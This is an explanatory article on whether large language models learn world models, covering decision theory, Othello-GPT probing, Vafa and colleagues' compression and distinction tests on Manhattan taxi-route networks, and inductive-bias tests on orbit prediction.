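# Brittle decisions and incomplete world models in large language models

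## What a world model is and why decisions depend on it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Each piece, called a token, is usually a short word or part of a longer one. In small research models, a token can also stand for a turn in a route or a move in a game. Almost all current language models use a network design called the transformer. After this initial training, developers train the model to follow instructions, and many now also train it to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Models trained to do this are called reasoning models.

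People first used large language models to produce text and now also use them to make decisions, such as which line of code to change, which diagnosis to check first, or whether to reorder stock. The decisions are often good, but they sometimes go wrong when a detail of the situation changes in a way that would hardly trouble a competent person. A popular explanation is that language models have no reliable internal model of how the world works, so they do well only in situations that resemble their training data. This explanation may be right, partly right or out of date, but it is hard to tell which without first defining "world model", a phrase researchers use for at least three different things.

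Agents make many of these decisions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effect and use that feedback to adjust what they do next. It divides an agent built on a language model into the model and a harness, the software that writes the prompts, calls outside tools, keeps track of the state of the task and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing. A failure can come from either part. A model on its own carries nothing from one call to the next except the text it receives, so if an agent tries the same locked door twice, the model may be poor, or the harness may have deleted the record that the door was locked.

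### States, transitions and the decision rule

The state of a situation is everything about it that matters for what can happen next. In chess, that means the position of the pieces, whose turn it is and some of the game's history, because a position that occurs three times can end the game in a draw. A transition is the change from one state to the next when somebody acts. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, defines a world model as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent chooses the action. A world model is useful because the agent can run it on actions that nobody has tried yet.

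The standard rule for choosing combines such predictions with a measure of how good each outcome would be. Write s for the current state, a for an action and s′ for a state that might follow. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ follows when the decision-maker does a in s, and U(s′) is the utility, or value, of ending up there. The rule is then:

> Choose the action a that maximises the sum, over all possible s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′).

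P is the world model and U is the goal. When a task takes many steps, U(s′) has to include what the decision-maker can still achieve from s′, so calculating it requires running the model several steps ahead.

### A town with six junctions

Take a town with six junctions and seven streets:

```
A --- B --- C
|     |     |
D --- E --- F
```

Two people deliver parcels there. Ruth has memorised one route for every pair of start and destination, thirty routes in all. Max has memorised none but carries a map. On an ordinary day both deliver everything, so they would get the same mark if scored on ordinary trips.

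Then roadworks close the street between B and C. Ruth's route from A to F runs A, B, C, F. She meets a barrier at B, and the route she has memorised from B to F also goes through C. Max crosses the closed street off his map and drives B, E, F. Ruth's failure is an example of brittleness, which is a large drop in performance after a change that leaves the task equally solvable. Here the task is equally solvable because every junction can still be reached from every other. Ruth's performance drops only on routes that used the closed street, and not on others such as D to E, so an average over all thirty routes would make her look only a little worse than Max.

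The closure is also an example of novel conditions, which differ from past experience (for a language model, from its training data) in a way that matters for the right decision. Repainting the bakery at B would not count, because it doesn't change which way to drive. But a driver who had learned "turn right at the red bakery" would get lost if the bakery were painted blue. Her rule is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives right answers in familiar cases without representing why they are right. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a 2019 case in which a neural language model relied on superficial features, such as how many words two sentences shared, to do very well on a test of whether one logically implies the other. Its performance fell dramatically on sentence pairs where that shortcut did not work.

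There is a middle ground between a list of routes and a map. Standing at the barrier, Ruth might recall her routes from B to E and from E to F and drive one after the other. Her list would then give her some of the benefits of a map. A real network could easily fall in between too, combining pieces correctly in some parts of town but not in others.

Max needs the decision rule when he is unsure. Suppose he is at B on his way to F and has heard a rumour of roadworks on the street to C. Going through C takes 10 minutes if the street is open and 20 if he has to turn back. Going through E takes 12 minutes either way. If he puts the chance of a closure at 30 per cent, the expected time through C is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 minutes, so he should go through E.

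Max can still end up at the barrier for different reasons. He may be certain that the street is open, expect a 10-minute trip and apply the rule correctly to a wrong model of the world. He may believe there is a 30 per cent chance of closure but turn towards C out of habit, which is a bad choice despite a correct model. Or he may have a perfect map but be wrong about where he is on it, so that the error lies in the state. An observer would see the same wrong turn in all three cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to ask Max separately where he thinks he is, how likely he thinks the closure is and which way he means to go. Likewise, a language model's bad decision alone is weak evidence about its world model.

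An incomplete or inaccurate world model can be good enough for one decision and ruinous for the next. In Max's case, the two routes are equally good when the chance of a closure is 20 per cent, so he will take the same turn whether he believes the chance is 30 per cent or 90. This is a reason to judge world models by the quality of the decisions they make possible, as Chu and colleagues propose. They also grade models by what they can do. A "predictor" gets the next step right. A "simulator" chains steps together, so that Max can compare whole trips before he sets off, and it keeps to the rules of the domain, such as not driving through buildings. An "evolver" revises the model when its predictions fail, as Max does when he crosses out the street. A closure he hears about on the radio tests his planning, while one he has to discover also tests whether he corrects the map.

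### Three things called a world model

Research communities use the term "world model" differently. Chu and colleagues point out that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated images look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. For language models, three meanings matter most.

One kind of world model is structure that a network has learned and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers cannot read this structure directly from the weights, so they look for it indirectly. They can train a probe, a simple predictor, to read some fact, such as a board position, from the network's internal activity. They can also compare the network's outputs with what a correct map would allow, as one team did with a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan.

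A model can also write out its world model as it works, in notes, rules or program code. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept a compact record of the puzzle's state (the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms) and part of its transition rule (which control performed which operation).

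In the remaining sense, a world model is a separate simulator that engineers train to predict an environment. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, is the best-known advocate of this approach. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, he suggested in a 2022 position paper that humans may act well in situations they have never met because they can learn internal models of how the world works. The same article describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and then improves its behaviour by "imagining" future scenarios inside it.

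Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. A probe may find an accurate board position in a network that doesn't use it to choose a move. An agent may keep excellent notes on a puzzle without anything in its weights that resembles the puzzle, just as a person with a poor memory can navigate from a sketch. Writing accurate notes about something unfamiliar still takes some ability, and it would be odd to call that ability mimicry. The success of DreamerV3 is evidence that simulators are useful to agents, but it leaves open whether a language model has formed something similar without anyone designing it to.

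### The dispute over language models

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of things in the world. Ordinary software contains many such models. A chess program stores which piece stands on which square and updates the record after every move, and a physics engine does the same for objects and their motions. Marcus argues that one can't point to the place in a language model that holds everything about a given person, or to the procedure that updates it. He attributes invented book titles, wrong birthplaces and broken rules all to this gap.

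Marcus's main example is chess. After White's first move only 20 positions are possible, so a system can reply sensibly from memory. By the middle of the game there are billions, memory covers few of them, and the models he discusses begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that jump in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher, whom Marcus quotes, got OpenAI's o3 to play illegal moves after four moves in one case and six in another. These observations are of mid-2025 systems and are not evidence about the models of late 2026.

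Errors also do not prove that a system lacks a world model. A system that recites a rule and then breaks it might have no representation of the board, or it might equally have one and fail to use it, like Max turning towards C out of habit. Marcus himself cites work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, which found that language models can encode simple propositions faithfully but fail to decode them faithfully. He suspects that encoding would also break down in more complex cases, but he offers this as an intuition.

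The opposing view is that learning to predict text pushes a network towards a model of the world. People write about things that have states, and tracking those states helps to predict the text. The amount to memorise also grows quickly. Ruth needs thirty routes for a town of seven streets, and in a town of a thousand junctions she would need 999,000, while Max's map would grow only to a few thousand streets. On this view, a learner with limited memory will, under enough pressure, learn the map instead of the routes. Supporters can also use Marcus's numbers on chess, because if memory covers so few middle-game positions, a network that kept playing legally there would need to have learned something more general. The best-known evidence is a January 2023 experiment that found a representation of the board inside a network trained on the game Othello. Marcus called it the only solid result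 of its kind that he had seen.

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) accept that probes find entities, spatial relations and some elementary physics inside language models, but object that the training objective doesn't require this structure to be consistent or to update correctly when somebody acts. Different states of the world can also produce the same sentence, so text alone may not determine which state produced it. These arguments give good reason to doubt that training guarantees a world model, but weaker reason to doubt that one exists. They also fit initial training better than later training, in which developers now reward many models for actions that succeed. In a small case study, the same researchers turned the written rules of a game into a simulator and trained agents inside it. Those agents won about 79 per cent of their games, against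 11 per cent for language models that played from the text. But the agents had practised the game, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from having an explicit state.

An older exchange shows why examples have done little to settle the dispute. In the days of GPT-3, Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* pointed out that later versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus had answered that the newer systems just had more data and still lacked "cognitive models of the world". If more data can always explain a fix, listing failures and fixes proves little. The useful evidence would be performance under novel conditions that no amount of similar data covers.

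Marcus has since shifted on part of this. In June 2025 he wrote that language models never induce a proper world model of anything. In March 2026, Belle and Marcus (2026) still argued in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* against relying on scale alone and for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In September he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that GPT-6 Astra explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic world models, and said the key open question was how robust that ability is. In October, when OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results, Marcus (2026) allowed in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system could be a legitimate step towards general intelligence, but wrote that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to know whether the method works outside mathematics. So he now grants that a system built around a language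 model can write out a world model, and the disagreement is now about how far that ability extends. Astra's notes don't settle his older claim about what the weights contain.

LeCun has conceded less. He left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a start-up that aims to build systems that understand the physical world and can plan in it. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that systems which manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart. He was still describing language models as a dead end in July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His case ought to be strongest in the physical world, but there is an awkward counterexample there. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra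 to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with striking results after five attempts. One painting, made by an employee of the company that sells the model, is little evidence of reliability, but it makes it harder to argue that a general-purpose language model cannot control a body at all without a separately trained simulator.

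## Testing whether a model has learned the map behind its data

It is hard to check whether a language model has learned a correct model of the world, because nobody can write down the correct model of everything people write about. Researchers can write one down for a board game or a street network, so they have trained small transformers only on lists of moves or turns and compared what the networks learned with the true board or map. Looking for the map inside a network can give nearly the opposite answer from checking whether its outputs fit any single map, as happened with one network trained on taxi routes.

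### A board inside a network

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player needs to know the current colours of discs all over the board, which a list of past moves doesn't include.

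Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc was one token. The researchers gave the network no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memory cannot explain the random-game result, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained again.

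They then trained probes to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so the probe was not just computing the board itself from traces of the move list.

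*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probe had done badly. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, so the label for a black disc flips after every move. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the same network, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. A probe that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information, because the researcher may have looked for the wrong thing.

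To check whether the network also uses this board, Li and colleagues edited the internal activity so that one disc changed colour in the probe's output. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every illegal move it included and every legal move it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (2.59 errors down to 0.06), which the training data cannot have contained. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by a simpler method, adding a fixed direction to the activity at each layer.

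This is good evidence that a network trained only on prediction can learn a representation of state and use it to choose its outputs. A list of surface correlations would not easily explain this result.

 

The experiments also leave open how the network computes the board and how it uses the board to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then derives the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still changes the moves in that part of the game, so they suspect that several mechanisms work in parallel. A probe also can't show whether the network computes the board by one general procedure for flipping discs or by hundreds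 of small rules that each cover a narrow set of cases. And producing a readable board may not require much computation, since Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read it with a linear probe even in a single-layer network.

### Why legal moves are a weak test

Li and colleagues also used a simpler measure, the share of predicted moves that are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network can score almost perfectly on this measure with no world model.

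They consider worlds that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, a finite set of moves and a table that gives the next state for each state and move. In the town with six junctions, the states are the junctions, the moves are north, south, east and west, and the table includes entries such as "east from A leads to B". Illegal moves lead to a reject state with no way out. Othello and chess fit the same description, with far more states.

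A network has recovered the automaton if, after any legal sequence, the continuations it can produce are exactly the legal ones. Since networks give almost everything some tiny probability, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if each of its tokens gets more than a threshold, usually 1 per cent. They prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if it gets the set of legal next moves exactly right after every sequence. A network that is right 99 per cent of the time may still be far from recovering it.

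Their counterexample is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. Now take a model that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one in seven. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and 1,000 of those 1,001 heights leave room for another. The share of boards on which all seven columns have room is therefore:

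> (1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3 per cent

Any move the model makes on those boards is legal, so it passes the test more than 99 per cent of the time even though it contains no information about the board.

The remedy comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, which implies that for any two different states of an automaton in its smallest form, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence can be long. If two Connect-4 boards differ only in one column, with three spaces left on one board and fifty on the other, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them is four moves in that column. Vafa and colleagues call the sequences that are legal from both states the interior. The boundary consists of sequences that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at the last move. For one pair of boards in their paper, the interior contains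 about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves. Checking only the next move will almost never reach the boundary.

In the small town, "south" is on the boundary between B and E because a driver can go south from B but not from E. "West, south" is also on the boundary. A driver can go west from either junction, but that leads to A from B and to D from E, and only A has a street to the south.

### Compression and distinction

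Vafa and colleagues turn this into two measurements. One, sequence compression, tests whether a network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. In the town, a driver who starts at A can reach E by going east and then south, or south and then east, and she has the same options next either way. For each test, the researchers take two such histories and let the network generate 30 continuations after one of them. They then check whether it accepts all 30 after the other. The pair fails if the network rejects even one token. The score is the average share of pairs that pass.

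Sequence distinction tests whether the network separates histories that lead to different states. It has two parts:

Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that is legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

The blind Connect-4 model accepts every continuation after every history, so its recall is zero, but it would get a perfect score on compression. A good score on one measure is weak evidence that a network has learned the map behind its data unless it also does well on the other.

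### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used records of New York taxi rides from 2014 and a street graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers made three training sets. The first contained the shortest route for each ride. The second, the "noisy" set, contained the shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street, as if traffic had slowed some of them. The third contained random walks through the city instead of efficient routes.

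The networks used the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but the researchers trained them from scratch on directions alone. They never processed a sentence of English, so the result does not show what chatbots know about New York, though people sometimes retell it that way. The shortest-route network had 89 million weights and the other two had 1.5 billion.

By ordinary standards they were very good. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were legal, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. Probes recovered the current intersection in at least 91 per cent of cases. The new measurements gave a different picture:

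| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map from the random-walk network still contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random mistakes could not explain the distortions in the network's map.

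The detour test is the closest to ordinary brittleness. At each turn, with some probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a possible way to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
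| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop to 69 per cent suggests that the network seldom recovered from even one detour. The shortest routes average about 39 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, around two thirds of trips would have none. The network had seemed to navigate very well, but it had the same problem as Ruth at the barrier.

The evidence for an incoherent map is weaker for the random-walk network than for the networks trained on efficient routes. The random-walk network's compression score depends heavily on the acceptance threshold, rising from 0.16 at a threshold of 10 per cent to 0.79 at 0.01 per cent, while its distinction scores stay close to perfect. The shortest-route network still does badly at the lower threshold, scoring 0.36 for compression and 0.29 for each part of distinction.

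### A faithful map and an unreliable position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reran the tests on these networks and got nearly the same compression scores (0.101, 0.054 and 0.524). They then examined the networks' internal activity and found an accurate map of Manhattan in the random-walk network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from this activity at least nine times out of ten.

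The researchers also tested for streets, the transitions of this world. They trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at an intersection, which intersection each legal move would lead to. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the probes were right for 89.2 per cent of moves. The network also uses the map, because when the researchers edited its internal representation of its position from one intersection to another, its next move was right for the new place in 93 per cent of 200 test cases, and in none without the edit.

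A separate signal, which the researchers call a goal compass, represents the direction of the destination. After they removed it, more than 99 per cent of the network's moves were still legal, meaning that it almost always followed real streets, but it reached only 23 per cent of distant destinations, down from 94 per cent.

The model's routes implied a strange city because it sometimes picked a move that would be legal at a different intersection. The network has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their patterns overlap, and activating one partly activates others. The pattern for the true position is usually strong enough to dominate, but it becomes weak when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, which hardly occurs in the training data. Noise can then make the pattern for a wrong intersection the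 strongest. States with at least 60 moves made and 20 still to go were 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of test rides, but produced 57 per cent of the illegal moves in the test.

In the earlier example, this would be Max having a perfect map but being wrong about where he is. It also explains how the network could fail the control that Vafa and colleagues designed. They had ruled out random errors, but not errors like mistaking one intersection for another with a similar pattern.

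Many of these mistakes do no visible harm. The network uses similar patterns for intersections with the same legal moves, so when it confuses two of them, its next move is often still legal, and the record of recent positions can then correct the mistake. This is another reason why counting legal moves is a weak test of whether the network has learned the map.

Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression score measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and found that the network had correctly located both routes at the shared intersection in every pair. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from very near to very far, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. A low score can therefore mean that the network gets lost on long trips, rather than that it failed to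 recognise that two routes lead to the same place.

Their explanation is convincing but probably incomplete. When they kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the compression score rose only from 0.524 to 0.691, and 2.7 per cent of test rides still failed the check for legal moves. The difference between having no map and using a good one badly matters little to somebody who just needs reliable directions, because both lead to wrong turns. It matters to anyone trying to fix the network, because a network with no map has to learn one, while this one may mostly need training on long, awkward trips.

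### What varied training data changes

Beckmann and colleagues found much less evidence of a map in the other two networks. By the measure that gave 99.6 per cent for random walks, they could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17.1 per cent in the noisy one. Vafa and colleagues had read the position correctly in 91 and 92 per cent of cases with a different kind of probe, so the level depends on the method. Both networks did have a goal compass. They had apparently learned the direction of the destination and many good routes, but little of the street map.

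The likely reason is that efficient routes leave out most of what a map contains. A driver who always takes the best route never enters the wrong street, so her records have no examples of getting back from one. Random walks include bad turns of every kind. The random-walk set also had 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-route set. But the noisy set had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route set, and the model trained on it was much larger but had no better a compression score. This suggests that variety matters more than the amount of data.

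Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello when they applied their measurements to both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, the random-game version completed 97 per cent of games legally, compared with 5 per cent for the championship version. Here, though, the amount of training data is a serious rival explanation, because there were more than a hundred times as many random games.

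Work on other tasks agrees with this, at least in direction. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared chess networks on 15,000 new games and found that those trained on random games matched the true board better than those trained on curated ones. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) disturbed a model's road routes and found that its ability to recover depended heavily on how often the training data had included turns at the places involved.

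The implications for large language models are unclear. Most writing describes people doing sensible things, so it resembles championship games more than random play. But there is far more of it, it includes many accounts of mistakes, and models trained by reward also make their own mistakes during training. Even so, a network can predict very well from rich data without learning the rule that produced the data, much as someone can predict a planet's path without knowing the law of gravity.

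### Seating puzzles and large language models

Vafa and colleagues ran one test on real language models. In their puzzles, three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible. Different statements can lead to the same state. For example, "B is in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from C" both put B in the middle and leave A and C at the ends, so any further statement must be consistent with both or with neither.

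The researchers gave eight models two such sets of statements and asked, for up to five further statements, whether each was possible. A model failed if it gave different answers for the two sets. GPT-4 solved every ordinary puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. The scores for compression ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 to 0.53 for the largest version of Qwen 1.5. (The paper's text puts the maximum at 40 per cent, but its table of results has the higher figure.)

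These are poor results for such a small puzzle, particularly as the models could reason in writing before they answered. But the scoring is harsh. If errors on the five statements were independent, a model that gave matching answers 73 per cent of the time would score about 0.21. Inconsistent answers also don't show whether a model failed to work out the possible arrangements or worked them out and then misjudged the new statement, and the taxi network is a reason not to assume the former.

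Evidence from inside larger models is more limited than for the small networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout, with similar internal features. This extends the Othello result to bigger and more varied networks, but only after training on the game. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study closer to everyday use, in which Michael Lepori and others found that language models can build a representation from the material in a prompt and then sometimes fail to use it. This fits the pattern in the taxi network, which had the information but failed in using it.

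*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that would suit current models better, since it needs no access to their internal activity or token probabilities. A model receives a list of chess moves and writes down the resulting position. The score depends on how much the legal move sequences from its answer overlap with those from the true position, so an error counts for more if it changes what can happen next. The researchers note that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to track the game, because it may only have made a mistake writing out the position.

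Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the seating puzzles on a model from 2025 or 2026, and the 2026 rerun of the taxi tests used the small purpose-built networks. GPT-4's score of 0.21 therefore describes a model several generations old. Current reasoning models may well solve the puzzle easily by listing the six possible arrangements and crossing them off one by one.

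## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

Training a network to predict tokens rewards correct predictions regardless of how the network makes them, and many rules can make the same predictions on the training data but different ones elsewhere. Suppose somebody studies gravity by dropping stones from heights of up to 100 metres. Over that range, a constant acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared and Newton's inverse-square law agree to within about 0.003 per cent, so her measurements would hardly distinguish them. At the distance of the Moon, the two rules differ by a factor of about 3,600.

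In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also covers cannonballs, tides and satellites. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits learns Newton's law. Keyon Vafa, who also led the study of taxi routes, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the team did not ask whether AI could ever get from predictions to such a law, only "have they done it so far".

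### Measuring inductive bias

The method starts from the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, if any function could have produced the data, no learning method does better than another on average. A learner that does well must therefore favour some kinds of function over others when there are too few data to determine the function. This preference is its inductive bias. A world model also narrows the possible functions, because it allows an outcome to depend only on the state. So if a network has learned the world model, it should generalise from a few new examples in a way that depends only on the state.

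To test this, the researchers invent a small dataset by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on it, which means that they continue its training on the new examples, and record the labels it then gives to other inputs. They repeat this with 100 datasets, starting from the original network each time. They don't score accuracy, because a state that is missing from the examples has no right answer. Instead, they calculate two averages:

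> R-IB = E[ 1(m(x), m(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]
>
> D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m(x), m(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here φ(x) is the state input x leads to, and m(x) is the label the fine-tuned network gives x. The function 1(·,·) equals 1 if two labels match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is how often two inputs with the same state get the same label, and D-IB is how often two inputs with different states get different labels.

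Take the town with six junctions again, and start every trip at A. The invented label is whether there is a postbox where the trip ends. Suppose the network has learned a heuristic instead of the map, and its label depends only on the last move. It then always gives "south, east" and "east, east" the same label, although they end in different places. Its labels after fine-tuning on four datasets might be:

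| Dataset | East, south (ends at E) | South, east (ends at E) | East, east (ends at C) | South, east, east, north (ends at C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has two pairs of trips that end at the same junction. Their labels match in four of the eight cases, so R-IB is 0.5, whereas a network with the map would score 1. Each row also has four pairs that end at different junctions. Their labels differ in six of the 16 cases, so D-IB is 0.375. A network with the map would score about 0.5, because random labels for two junctions match half the time. As with compression and distinction, the test needs both scores, because a network that always output "postbox" would have a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

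### Planets without gravity

For the orbit experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote each system as a sequence of positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position.

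In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These quantities are continuous, so the researchers used a continuous version of the test. They compared the fine-tuned network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and checked whether inputs that got similar predictions from the oracle also got similar predictions from the network. The network's predictions often differed for very similar states, and it also made similar predictions for states that were very different.

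They then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which by Newton's law is F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits, to find the law its predictions implied. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they gave the true state to a simple nearest-neighbour method, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

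The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. That is probably too strong, because the five galaxies were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, not regions with different physics. If the search finds a different formula for each draw, then most likely no short formula fits the predictions. The result is still evidence against the network having learned Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network learned five other laws.

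Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't mention that the values were forces. The masses within one solar system are fixed, so force times squared distance is the same at every point, and a model that applied Newton's law could calculate all the missing values from a single known one. Most of the answers were poor. These models could surely have recited Newton's law, so either they didn't recognise that it applied or they couldn't carry out hundreds of calculations in writing. The test covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about the models of late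 2026.

### Lily pads and Othello

The researchers repeated the test in two worlds with a finite number of states, the board game Othello and a line of up to five positions. Vafa compares the line to a row of lily pads. A frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves, and the network has to work out the frog's position from the calls. Two of the five network designs they tested, the LSTM and Mamba-2, carry a running summary from one step to the next.

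| Network | Five pads: R-IB | Five pads: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks did well with two or three pads, but their scores fell as the number of pads grew, and the transformer did worst. On Othello, training on moves left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, although 99.9 per cent of its top predictions were legal moves.

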